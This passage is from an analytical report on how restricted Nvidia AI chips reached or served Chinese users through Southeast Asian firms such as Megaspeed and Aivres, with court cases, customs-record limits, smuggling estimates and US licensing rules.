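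The Times figure also made it look as if Megaspeed had stopped buying. A letter from Senator Cotton's office, based on the Times report, said the company had stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down in the summer of 2025. The November deliveries show that such a conclusion can quickly go out of date.

### What the 50,000 refers to

| Quantity | Processors | Basis |
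|---|---|---|
| Imported from 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| Arrived in November 2025 | at least 17,544 | Malaysian customs records |
| Blackwell processors that Nvidia's staff saw in data centres | a few thousand | inventory details given to US officials |
| Shortfall in the count Nvidia gave US officials | 50,000 | Bloomberg's comparison |
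| Nvidia's count, by subtraction | about 86,000 | 136,000 − 50,000 |

Summaries of Bloomberg's work describe the shortfall differently. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) describes it as a gap in Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. Bloomberg's own summary line from December 2025, carried in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, compares imports with what Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres and puts the difference at tens of thousands of chips.

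Nvidia sells most of its data-centre processors through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains, so it may not know about some of its partners' sales. A chip missing from a sales count may therefore be running normally in a Malaysian data centre, whereas one missing from an inspection could be anywhere.

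The Blackwell figures allow a rough check. If more than half of the 136,000 processors were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, so they can't have seen many more than 70,000 processors there. The 86,000 would then have to include sales or warehouse stock, and the gap between imports and working equipment would be more than 60,000. But if "more than half" refers to value, Megaspeed may have imported only about 51,000 Blackwells, based on the average price of the November batch. An inspection could then have found about 86,000 processors, and nearly all of the missing ones would be Blackwells. On either reading, most of the Blackwells were not in the data centres that Nvidia checked.

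### From customs rows to processors

The quantity in a customs row may refer to chips, circuit boards, servers or whole racks. To work out the number of processors, an analyst has to identify the model and multiply the quantity by the processors in each unit, which is eight for a typical server and 72 for Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks. The November batch consisted of 17,544 "GB300 chips", which is not a multiple of 72, so it can't have consisted only of full racks. GB300 is also the name of a module in those racks that has two graphics processors. If the figure refers to modules, Megaspeed received about 35,000 processors at $22,400 each, which seems far too cheap for Nvidia's newest hardware. It more likely refers to single processors at about $44,900 each.

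Prices also provide a check on the total. Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $33,800 per processor, including its share of the server. Server and baseboard prices from earlier smuggling cases work out at about $22,500 to $51,000 per processor, so the average is plausible for a mixture of older and newer models. If Megaspeed had imported only 86,000, the average would be $53,500, which is more than it apparently paid for the newest chips alone. This suggests that a counting error doesn't explain the whole gap.

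The check fails if the same error inflated the November batch. The batch's true price would then be about $71,000 per processor, which is also believable, since w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes a planned purchase of Blackwells at about $69,400 each. A reader with the original rows could settle this by checking the weights and server model numbers.

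Adding up two countries' imports can also count the same server twice if it entered Malaysia first and Indonesia later. The Times reported that Megaspeed sent its chips to data centres in both countries. Replacement parts create import rows without adding to the number of machines in use. These errors all inflate the import total, but rows with vague descriptions would make it too low, which is presumably why Bloomberg wrote "at least".

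### Dates, warehouses and unvisited sites

The two counts may also end on different dates. The import total includes the November batch. If Nvidia made its count before then, those 17,544 processors would explain about 35% of the shortfall, leaving some 32,000 unaccounted for.

Nvidia's main explanation for the missing processors is that they are in separate warehouses. It said it had inspected these and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the quantities matched. Large stocks would make sense in mid-2025, because Megaspeed had bought most of its chips in a hurry to beat the permit system, probably before it had enough space and power to run them. Senator Cotton's letter also mentions controlled chips that US officials found still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. At the average import price, though, 50,000 processors are worth about $1.7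 billion, and they lose value as newer models come out. A company with that much idle hardware would have little reason to import another $787 million worth in November, unless it had already committed to the purchase or had a customer waiting.

Nvidia's staff may have missed some sites, since the data centres that Nvidia described to Washington differed from those in Megaspeed's own accounts. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited also told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. They may have held it under another company's name, or Megaspeed may have moved it before Bloomberg asked. If neither is true, Nvidia's count was too high and the real gap is larger.

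Megaspeed could also have sold some of the chips. A sale to another company in Malaysia might be legal and would produce no customs record, while a sale to China would need a licence. The missing $1.7 billion could be part of the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian server statistics, but so could many other companies' shipments.

Epoch AI counts Megaspeed among the evidence for large-scale diversion by cloud companies. That is a reasonable judgement about the whole trade, because servers in warehouses and timing differences seem unlikely to explain the entire shortfall, but the case against Megaspeed itself is weaker, since Bloomberg's own report cited no clear evidence of illegal transfers. An inspector could resolve most of the doubt by checking the serial numbers on the machines against a list from the server makers.

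### Nvidia's ban and the November deliveries

The import records are stronger evidence on whether Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Nvidia told The Wall Street Journal that since June 2025 it had allowed nobody to sell or ship its products to Megaspeed, and that this ban was still in force. The Commerce and Justice departments say Megaspeed went on Nvidia's "no sell" list that same month. The 17,544 GB300s arrived five months later.

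Nvidia said the Commerce Department had since allowed it to send parts and replacement components, but $787 million is far too much for repairs. A server maker could have delivered machines under an order placed before the ban, or built them from chips it had bought for other customers. A ban by Nvidia works only if its partners follow it. Similarly, Western chipmakers' withdrawal from Russia did not stop traders from selling their products there.

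Nvidia's other statements make the ban harder to understand. In mid-November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and had been told no. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner a year later.

### Denials and inquiries

Nvidia has consistently denied that its chips went to China. In October 2025 it said its staff had found Megaspeed "running a small commercial cloud", although the company had imported at least $2 billion of hardware. It also said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. In mid-November it said its visits had confirmed that the processors "are where they are supposed to be". By mid-December it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

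Megaspeed says it is a Singapore company that complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. In November 2026, it announced an audit to account for all its restricted processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, a year before either newspaper published. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* describes the chronology that the Commerce and Justice Departments released in November 2026. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials and Singaporean police made an in-person check at Megaspeed in Singapore the following month. The Justice Department now leads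 a criminal investigation.

The New York Times gave a more complicated account of the handover, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In that account, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025 and mentioned that a senior official had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting, and the official told them to handle the case by the book. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

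Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that there was no clear evidence of violations. On 13 November 2026 it said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) described the companies involved as not in the clear. Malaysian customs can see both the imports and the exports, so it is better placed than any newspaper to compare them.

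Other evidence comes from Shanghai. Megaspeed told investors in 2024 that it had built a very large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Reporters then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia processors. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported on 28 November that two Chinese firms had installed restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Even if they did, someone would have to match those chips to Speedmatrix's imports to show that they were the missing ones.

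### Aivres

In September 2026 the New York Times examined Aivres, the buyer's main supplier. Asia Times reports that the newspaper reviewed thousands of shipping records, along with corporate documents and supply contracts. The newspaper found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, or about $240 million a month. More than $3 billion of this was servers with Blackwell chips. At the two prices per processor above, $3 billion would buy roughly 43,000 to 67,000 Blackwells.

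This total overlaps with Bloomberg's $4.6 billion for Megaspeed, so adding the two would count many of the same servers twice. Aivres supplied most of the nearly $2 billion of goods that the Times had found in Speedmatrix's records, so those sales probably make up between a fifth and a third of the $5.6 billion.

Inspur renamed its Californian business Aivres in 2023, after the United States blacklisted Inspur that March, but the business kept the same offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). A researcher who searched the shipper field for "Inspur" after the change would have found nothing. Inspur's listed subsidiary still mentioned Aivres in its August 2023 interim report but omitted it from the annual report published in April 2024. Older company reports can therefore reveal a connection that the newest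 one leaves out.

Inspur's current stake in Aivres is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was 33%, while some Chinese commentators claim, without citing any official announcement, that a different state-owned group controls the company. In March 2025, the United States added six Inspur subsidiaries, but not Aivres, to the Entity List. That September, BIS introduced a rule extending restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by a listed one. The rule would not have covered Aivres, both because it is an American company and because Inspur's reported stake is below 50%.

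Summaries of the investigation also differ on where the servers went. IANS writes that they were "diverted to China" from Southeast Asia. Asia Times writes that they ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which could be true even if the machines never left Malaysia or Indonesia. The $5.6 billion figure measures exports to Southeast Asia, not the amount smuggled into China.

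CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported a similar ownership pattern on 25 November. CBS found that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. Shipment records might help to find such companies or show what they bought, but they could not show who owns the companies, which is the report's central claim.

### Indosat and INF Tech

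A smaller deal shows how Chinese companies can use Aivres's servers without importing them. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 processors from Aivres to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* gives 72 processors per rack, or 2,304 in total. INF Tech, a Chinese AI start-up, rents the processors' computing power from Indosat. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with the American rules then in force.

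INF Tech, the Chinese customer, would not appear in an Indonesian import record of this sale. The shipper was a Californian server maker, and the consignee was a well-known Indonesian company with an obvious use for computers. INF Tech appears only in the rental contract, and customs does not record the service it receives over the internet.

The 2,300 chips went to Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely, although PC Gamer's headline said they made their way to China. The same confusion between remote use and shipment probably explains some of the stronger claims about Aivres.

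| Supplier | Importer or buyer | Reported Chinese user | Where the chips are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly Aivres | Speedmatrix, for Megaspeed | Alibaba | Malaysia and Indonesia, with many unaccounted for |
| Aivres | Indosat | INF Tech | Indonesia |
| Aivres | Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | ByteDance | Malaysia, under a plan reported in March 2026 |

### When offshore use was lawful

Before November 2026, a company with no Chinese parent could generally buy restricted chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer, so Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's processors was not evidence of an offence. Nvidia and its critics in Congress largely agreed that such rentals were allowed. Nvidia defended them as a way to keep the world using American technology, while the critics saw a loophole that defeated the purpose of the controls.

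The legality of Megaspeed's purchases depends more on who controls the company. The Times reported in 2025 that the purchases would have been illegal without a licence if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. For a time, it was open to dispute whether such subsidiaries needed a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity from May 2025, when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without saying which parts still applied. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said in The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* that a policy change had let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips legally. BIS rejected that reading in its May 2026 clarification. A prosecutor would presumably have to show that Megaspeed was Chinese-controlled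 and that the rule was clear when it bought the chips.

According to the Times, serving Chinese customers remotely could be unlawful if the importer was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. An ordinary cloud company chooses its own equipment and bears the loss if a customer leaves. If a Chinese customer picked the servers, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them, the importer would look more like its purchasing agent. An import record can lead an investigator to the right company, but it would look the same in both cases, so the evidence would be in contracts and bank records.

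### The November 2026 rule

Some of this changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access took effect. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will serve Chinese-owned customers above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as a combined processing score of 12 million. An A100 scores 4,992, so the threshold is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s, or far fewer of the newer models. Indosat's 2,304 Blackwells would be well above the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing its machines between buildings. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later switches to this use.

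Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS tries to treat old rentals as violations, courts will test the lawyers' assurances about deals like Indosat's.

TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reported on 26 November that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Some of the bankers financing Aolani's project for ByteDance had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. Imports of AI servers into these countries should therefore fall in the following months, but the fall would mainly reflect the freeze rather than a drop in smuggling.

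Import records from the region may also become more incriminating but less reliable. Shipments already on their way could still arrive until 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). After that date, a record of restricted processors reaching a Malaysian company without an American parent means the sender needed a licence. But an importer without a licence now has a reason to describe its servers as something else.

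## Why AI servers bound for China seldom appear in public records

American prosecutors allege that one Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of them went on to China. C4ADS searched Vietnamese, Indian and Malaysian export records for 2023 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips going to China and Hong Kong, about 0.5% of the company's alleged purchases. Prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of the alleged diversion, $510 million in a few weeks of spring 2025, and C4ADS's total is less than 3% of that amount.

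Court cases and inquiries from 2025 and 2026 help explain why AI servers bound for China seldom appear in public records, because they describe the routes of particular machines. Each border crossing normally produces a known set of forms, so researchers can work out from a machine's route who holds those forms and whether a subscriber to a commercial database could have found them.

### Four cases

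The Hao Global case is the best established because the company and its owner, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

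The Wire China used the court papers to trace the first order. In November 2024 a logistics company collected 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Hsu had told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a second buyer, a Hong Kong logistics company, Hsu ordered 300 baseboards for $55.6 million and named a Thai AI company as the user. Commerce Department agents stopped the first 32 of these baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025.

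The rest of that case is unproven. Prosecutors say the ring then moved processors through warehouses around New York, where workers hid the brand, and that the export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. The two men they charged, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty by early 2026.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Willy Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three men directed a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from American assembly lines to Supermicro's site in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to China in unmarked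 boxes.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have pursued a related inquiry, which Chen's *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (2026) links to the Taiwanese company Albatron. EconoTimes reports that the prosecutors indicted nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors had entered China.

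Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that the US government was investigating Apex Logistics, a Singapore-based freight forwarder, over its suspected role in supplying AI chips to China. The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reports 47 suspected shipments. *S’pore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling* (Liang, 2026) relays the suspected route from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, in which servers went from Taiwan to the United States, then to another Asian country, then to Hong Kong and by road into mainland China. Apex said the US was concerned about a small number of shipments in 2024 that "may have involved" goods later forwarded to prohibited places. The company is cooperating with the investigation.

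In November 2026, Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese documents for a system of 72 Blackwell processors at a Shanghai data centre. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the system as a single rack. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, traced the numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. The sale to Malaysia is therefore well established, but the rack's presence in Shanghai rests on the documents, and nobody has determined who moved it.

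### The forms and who holds them

Court papers mention only some of the forms, so this table lists the ones that such journeys normally produce.

| Journey | Main documents | Who holds them | What a database subscriber could have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global: North Carolina to New York | sales order, delivery papers | Lenovo, the courier | nothing, as the goods crossed no border |
| Hao Global: New York to Singapore and Hong Kong | US export declaration, air waybill, manifests | US government, the courier, customs in both places | nothing known to be for sale |
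| Supermicro: United States to Taiwan | US export declaration, transport document, Taiwanese import declaration | both governments, Supermicro, the carrier | if by sea, perhaps Supermicro's name as shipper |
| Supermicro: Taiwan to Company-1 | invoice, export and import declarations | Supermicro, Company-1, customs in both places | perhaps an ordinary import of servers, depending on the country |
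| Supermicro: Company-1 to China | export declaration, transport document, any Chinese import declaration | the logistics company, customs on both sides | at most a row that does not mention AI servers |
| Apex: Taiwan to the United States | transport document, manifest, US import declaration | US government, the forwarder, the carrier | if by sea, an ordinary import of servers |
| Apex: United States to Southeast Asia | US export declaration, house and master bills, import declaration | US government, Apex, the carrier, local customs | perhaps an import row, depending on the country |
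| Apex: onward to Hong Kong, then by road to the mainland | transport documents, any customs declarations | the transport companies, customs on each side | perhaps an export row from the transit country, nothing known for the road leg |
| Gigabyte: to Malaysia | invoice and serial numbers, import declaration | Gigabyte, its customer, Malaysian customs | perhaps an import row naming the customer |
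| Gigabyte: Malaysia to Shanghai | not public | not public | no row that anyone has published |

A subscriber would have found nothing about Hao Global's first shipment even if every form had been honest, because none of the governments on the route is known to let vendors sell its records of such a flight. Other shipments may have left a public record. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* describes falsified bills of lading and goods loaded onto boats, while The Wire China describes flights, so the two accounts may concern different consignments. If some left by sea, the public part of the outward manifest could have named Hao Global as shipper, with a general description of the cargo and no consignee. Even then, an unknown Houston company sending computer parts abroad would have attracted little attention.

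An outsider has the best chance of tracing the servers when they are imported into Southeast Asia. Company-1 had no need to hide these imports, since the alleged scheme depended on its looking like a genuine customer. If its country's import declarations were for sale, as Malaysia's and Indonesia's have been, a researcher could have added up the company's purchases and asked where it was putting all the servers.

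Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that the defendants responded with false data-centre leases and non-working replicas of the servers. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025, although the real ones had allegedly already gone to China. The auditors knew exactly what Company-1 had bought and could enter its warehouses, which no database subscriber can do, yet their count allegedly failed to reveal that the servers were gone.

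The forwarder's name would have been little help in the Apex inquiry. Apex describes itself as China's top airfreight forwarder in 2025, so its name must appear on a vast number of innocent consignments, among which 47 suspicious ones would not stand out. According to Bloomberg's sources, Apex works for the customers who buy the servers, so its house bills should name those customers.

No public evidence suggests that a purchased shipment record started any of the four cases. Agents in the Hao Global case learned of one warehouse from a tip. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case cite encrypted messages and surveillance video. Bloomberg found the Shanghai rack in Chinese documents.

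### What hides the shipments

The main reason is that nobody is known to sell recent Chinese import records with company names. Chinese importers do seem to declare many of these machines. In Juniewicz's comparison, $3.2 billion of server imports from Malaysia appear in China's statistics but not in Malaysia's. Many of those may not have been restricted AI servers, and some may have travelled through a third country. But importers declared them to Chinese customs as servers, and their value is more than 200 times what C4ADS found in its search. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so an importer in Shenzhen risks less by declaring them accurately than an exporter in Kuala Lumpur does. If vendors still sold Chinese records as they did until 2018, some of the buyers would probably be easy to find.

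False descriptions matter nearly as much, because they make unreliable the export records that researchers can buy instead. Hsu's guilty plea establishes that one large scheme used them. The claims about Gong's warehouses and Company-1's boxes are still allegations, though Malaysian customs found AI servers declared as electric components in October 2026.

A false or missing row matters more when each row covers so much value. Hsu's detained consignment of 32 baseboards was worth about $5.9 million at the price of the full order. The Chinese exports of chips to Russia that the Institute for Science and International Security studied averaged about $5,000 per record, so the same value of those chips would have filled nearly 1,200 rows. A researcher could lose half of those rows and still identify the buyer. The Shanghai rack, with 72 processors, would be worth roughly $3.2 million to $5 million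 at the prices reported for other Blackwell purchases, and it could cross a border as a single row. High values can also help expose a false description, because $5 million of "adapters" ought to look odd to a customs officer, but only if the declared value is honest and the officer sees the weight.

Shipments that travel by air can still appear in trade records. US law makes only ships' manifests public, so air shipments into and out of the country are hidden, but customs declarations elsewhere usually cover goods however they travel. The Malaysian consignments that AEOW/INPACT found, for example, went to China by plane and appeared in commercial data.

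American secrecy about foreign consignees also explains only part of the problem. Even if every buyer's name had been public, Hao Global's papers would have listed a false or intermediate one, and the consignee for the first leg of Supermicro's shipments would presumably have been the company's own site in Taiwan. The names would still help researchers, because an unfamiliar trading company receiving $10 million of hardware is a useful lead.

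Broad HS codes do the least to hide AI servers on their own. A complete server normally falls under heading 8471, which covers computers of all kinds, and a separate processor board can fall under 8473.30 with ordinary computer parts. Neither code distinguishes a machine with eight H100s from an office server. A model number in the description identifies the machine, so the codes matter mainly when the description is vague or false. An exporter can then use the correct code without revealing that the shipment contains controlled hardware.

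### The comparison with Russia

| | Western chips to Russia | AI servers to China |
|---|---|---|
| Import records with company names | on the market through 2023, patchy since | none known after 2018 |
| Who filled in the form that researchers use | the Russian importer | an exporter in a transit country |
| That person's reason to misdescribe the goods | small, as the import broke no Russian law | strong, as the export may break American or local law |
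| Brand | often in its own field | only if someone wrote it in the description |
| Typical value per record | about $5,000 in one large sample of chips | $268,000 in C4ADS's sample |
| Number of records | more than 800,000 for priority goods in ten months of 2023 | 50 in three years |

Exporters also had reasons to conceal their part in the Russian trade, but researchers knew not to trust the exporters' figures because they had the importers' forms as well. For China, they have only the exporters' records and national import totals without names. Much of the contrast between the two trades therefore comes from which forms were put on sale, and smugglers of AI servers may be no more skilful than the people who supplied Russian arms makers.

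The goods also differ. Fortune contrasts the advanced processors that reach China through front companies with the everyday microcontrollers that go to Russia. A cheap microcontroller has thousands of legitimate buyers, and many of the parts going to Russia were not controlled when they were first sold. This difference could explain some of the missing Chinese records even if both countries' customs data were equally open.

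Bloomberg's October 2024 investigation of Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, shows that AI servers can be traced. It followed Dell AI servers to Russia and identified the product, the exporter and the route. Those servers had the same broad customs codes and high value per box as the ones in the Chinese cases, so the product alone probably does not explain why servers bound for China seldom appear in public records.

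The destination evidently makes a large difference, but this example does not show why, because both Indian and Russian records were for sale and the decisive rows could have come from either. If they came from Russian import records, they support the view that the main problem is the lack of Chinese import records. If they came from Indian export records, they show how much an exporter reveals by describing goods accurately, and false descriptions are a larger part of the problem. An Indian company selling to Russia may also have felt safer naming the goods because India had not joined the Western controls.

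India had not joined the American controls on China either, yet C4ADS found few restricted chips leaving India for China. Smugglers supplying China may prefer shorter routes through Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong. One well-documented exporter is also too little evidence to estimate how many other AI servers reached Russia unnoticed. The Shreya case is good evidence that the product alone does not explain why so few China-bound servers appear in the records, but it isn't enough to determine exactly how much each of the other causes contributes.

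### The size of the shortfall

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate gives a better idea of the whole trade. Its median is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, measured by speed on 8-bit numbers, were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes processors that Chinese companies rent in other countries. C4ADS's 50 shipments probably held 260 to 470 processors, less than 0.1% of the median.

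Epoch reached the number by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The first estimate starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. Since neither figure is proven, Epoch allows for between half and all of the Supermicro servers having reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors. It then reduces the figures for all the cases to account for inaccurate reporting, and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light.

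That share, the detection rate, is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch gives a median of 25% and a range of 10–80% in its main text, but a median of 24.5% and a range of 10–60% in a note. It bases the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but chip smuggling may differ from both.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Taking three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median assumption that reports are 80% accurate reduces this to about 153,000:

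| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's own simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this half of the estimate, so the shortcut is close enough to show the pattern. The inconsistency between Epoch's text and its note matters only at the low end.

Epoch's other calculation starts with sellers inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. The median result for 2024 and 2025 is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The results of the two calculations are close, but they are not fully independent because both use some of the same reported deals. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington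 think tank, was 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch based part of its method on that work, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

Epoch's total is far from what C4ADS found, whatever reasonable detection rate is assumed. Shipment records still contributed a great deal to the estimate, because the Megaspeed allegation, which accounts for 39% of the alleged total, began with a comparison between purchased import declarations and Nvidia's count of what was in the data centres. The most useful records were of imports into Southeast Asia that looked legal.

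More cases have emerged since April. Tom's Hardware reported in November that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 processors at eight per machine. Epoch's total may already include some of them under another name, but new cases should keep emerging if most smuggling through 2025 went undetected.

### Better records and their costs

The Manifest Modernization Act would open American air manifests, which would help general research on electronics more than it would help find smuggled AI servers. It would have done little in these four cases. If Congress applied the terms that now govern ships leaving the United States, a reader could have learned that Hao Global was sending something to Singapore, but not who was buying it. Hsu could also have asked customs to withhold the company's name. Air imports would become easier to study, including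 the first leg of the route in the Apex inquiry, but servers arriving in the United States are not suspicious. Disclosure would also hurt every company that imports light, valuable goods and doesn't want competitors to identify its suppliers or thieves to learn where to find the goods.

Wider use of the confidential export declarations is more promising. The US government could share selected filings with customs services in Malaysia or Thailand, which could compare them with their own import and export records. With such a filing, Thai officials might have visited the company that Hsu named as the user of the second order. But more people could then see exporters' customers and prices, and a leak would be hard to undo. Publishing the filings in full would harm exporters more, and some might respond by writing less in them.

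Sharing American export declarations would also leave gaps. If Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, sent the Shanghai rack to Malaysia from outside the United States, there was no American declaration to share. For servers that Supermicro first sent to Taiwan, the American filing would have to be matched with a Taiwanese one. Governments could follow the whole route only by pooling their records.

Permits in partner countries create a record at the point where most of the alleged schemes diverted goods to China. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, so an exporter who hides the goods can now be breaking Malaysian law as well as American law. The October 2026 seizure shows that Malaysian officers can catch such a shipment. But smugglers will not apply for permits, so officers still have to pick the right shipments to inspect. Malaysia's rule evidently did not stop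 the rack that Gigabyte sold there in late 2025 from reaching Shanghai, if the documents placing it there are right. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in August 2026 that the country could not trace and verify the supply chain behind every product passing through it, Liang reports. Frequent inspections would be expensive for a port whose business depends on moving cargo quickly.

Since 19 November 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule has required American licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which moves the check to before the sale. The rule covers re-exports and transfers within those countries as well as exports from the United States. Suppliers must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, information that is not recorded on customs forms. Gigabyte's Malaysian customer would now need a licence for a similar rack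 unless it had an American parent, and so would Hsu's supposed Thai user. Company-1 would also need one if it was in one of the five countries. Had the rule applied then, officials would have had a reason to question its data-centre capacity before $2.5 billion of servers had left.

Smugglers could also use false leases to support a false licence application, and they can claim that the user is in the United States, as Hsu did for the first order. The exemption for American-owned buyers may also make front companies in the United States more attractive. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report these exempt sales. The reports will give officials another set of names to check, but the rule does not give database subscribers access to the reports.

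Trade could also move to countries outside the five. The commerce secretary can add countries to that list, and the bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. However, in July 2026 the bureau approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. The approval covers only named recipients, but shipment records from the Emirates do not seem to be for sale, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if chips leaked from an approved data centre.

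Licensing most burdens honest buyers, who must wait, and the officials who must read the applications. In a report quoted by CyberScoop, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security described "chronic underresourcing" at the bureau and noted that one shipment of advanced chips had cost more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget. If the bureau requires more forms without adding inspectors, it could simply collect more false statements.

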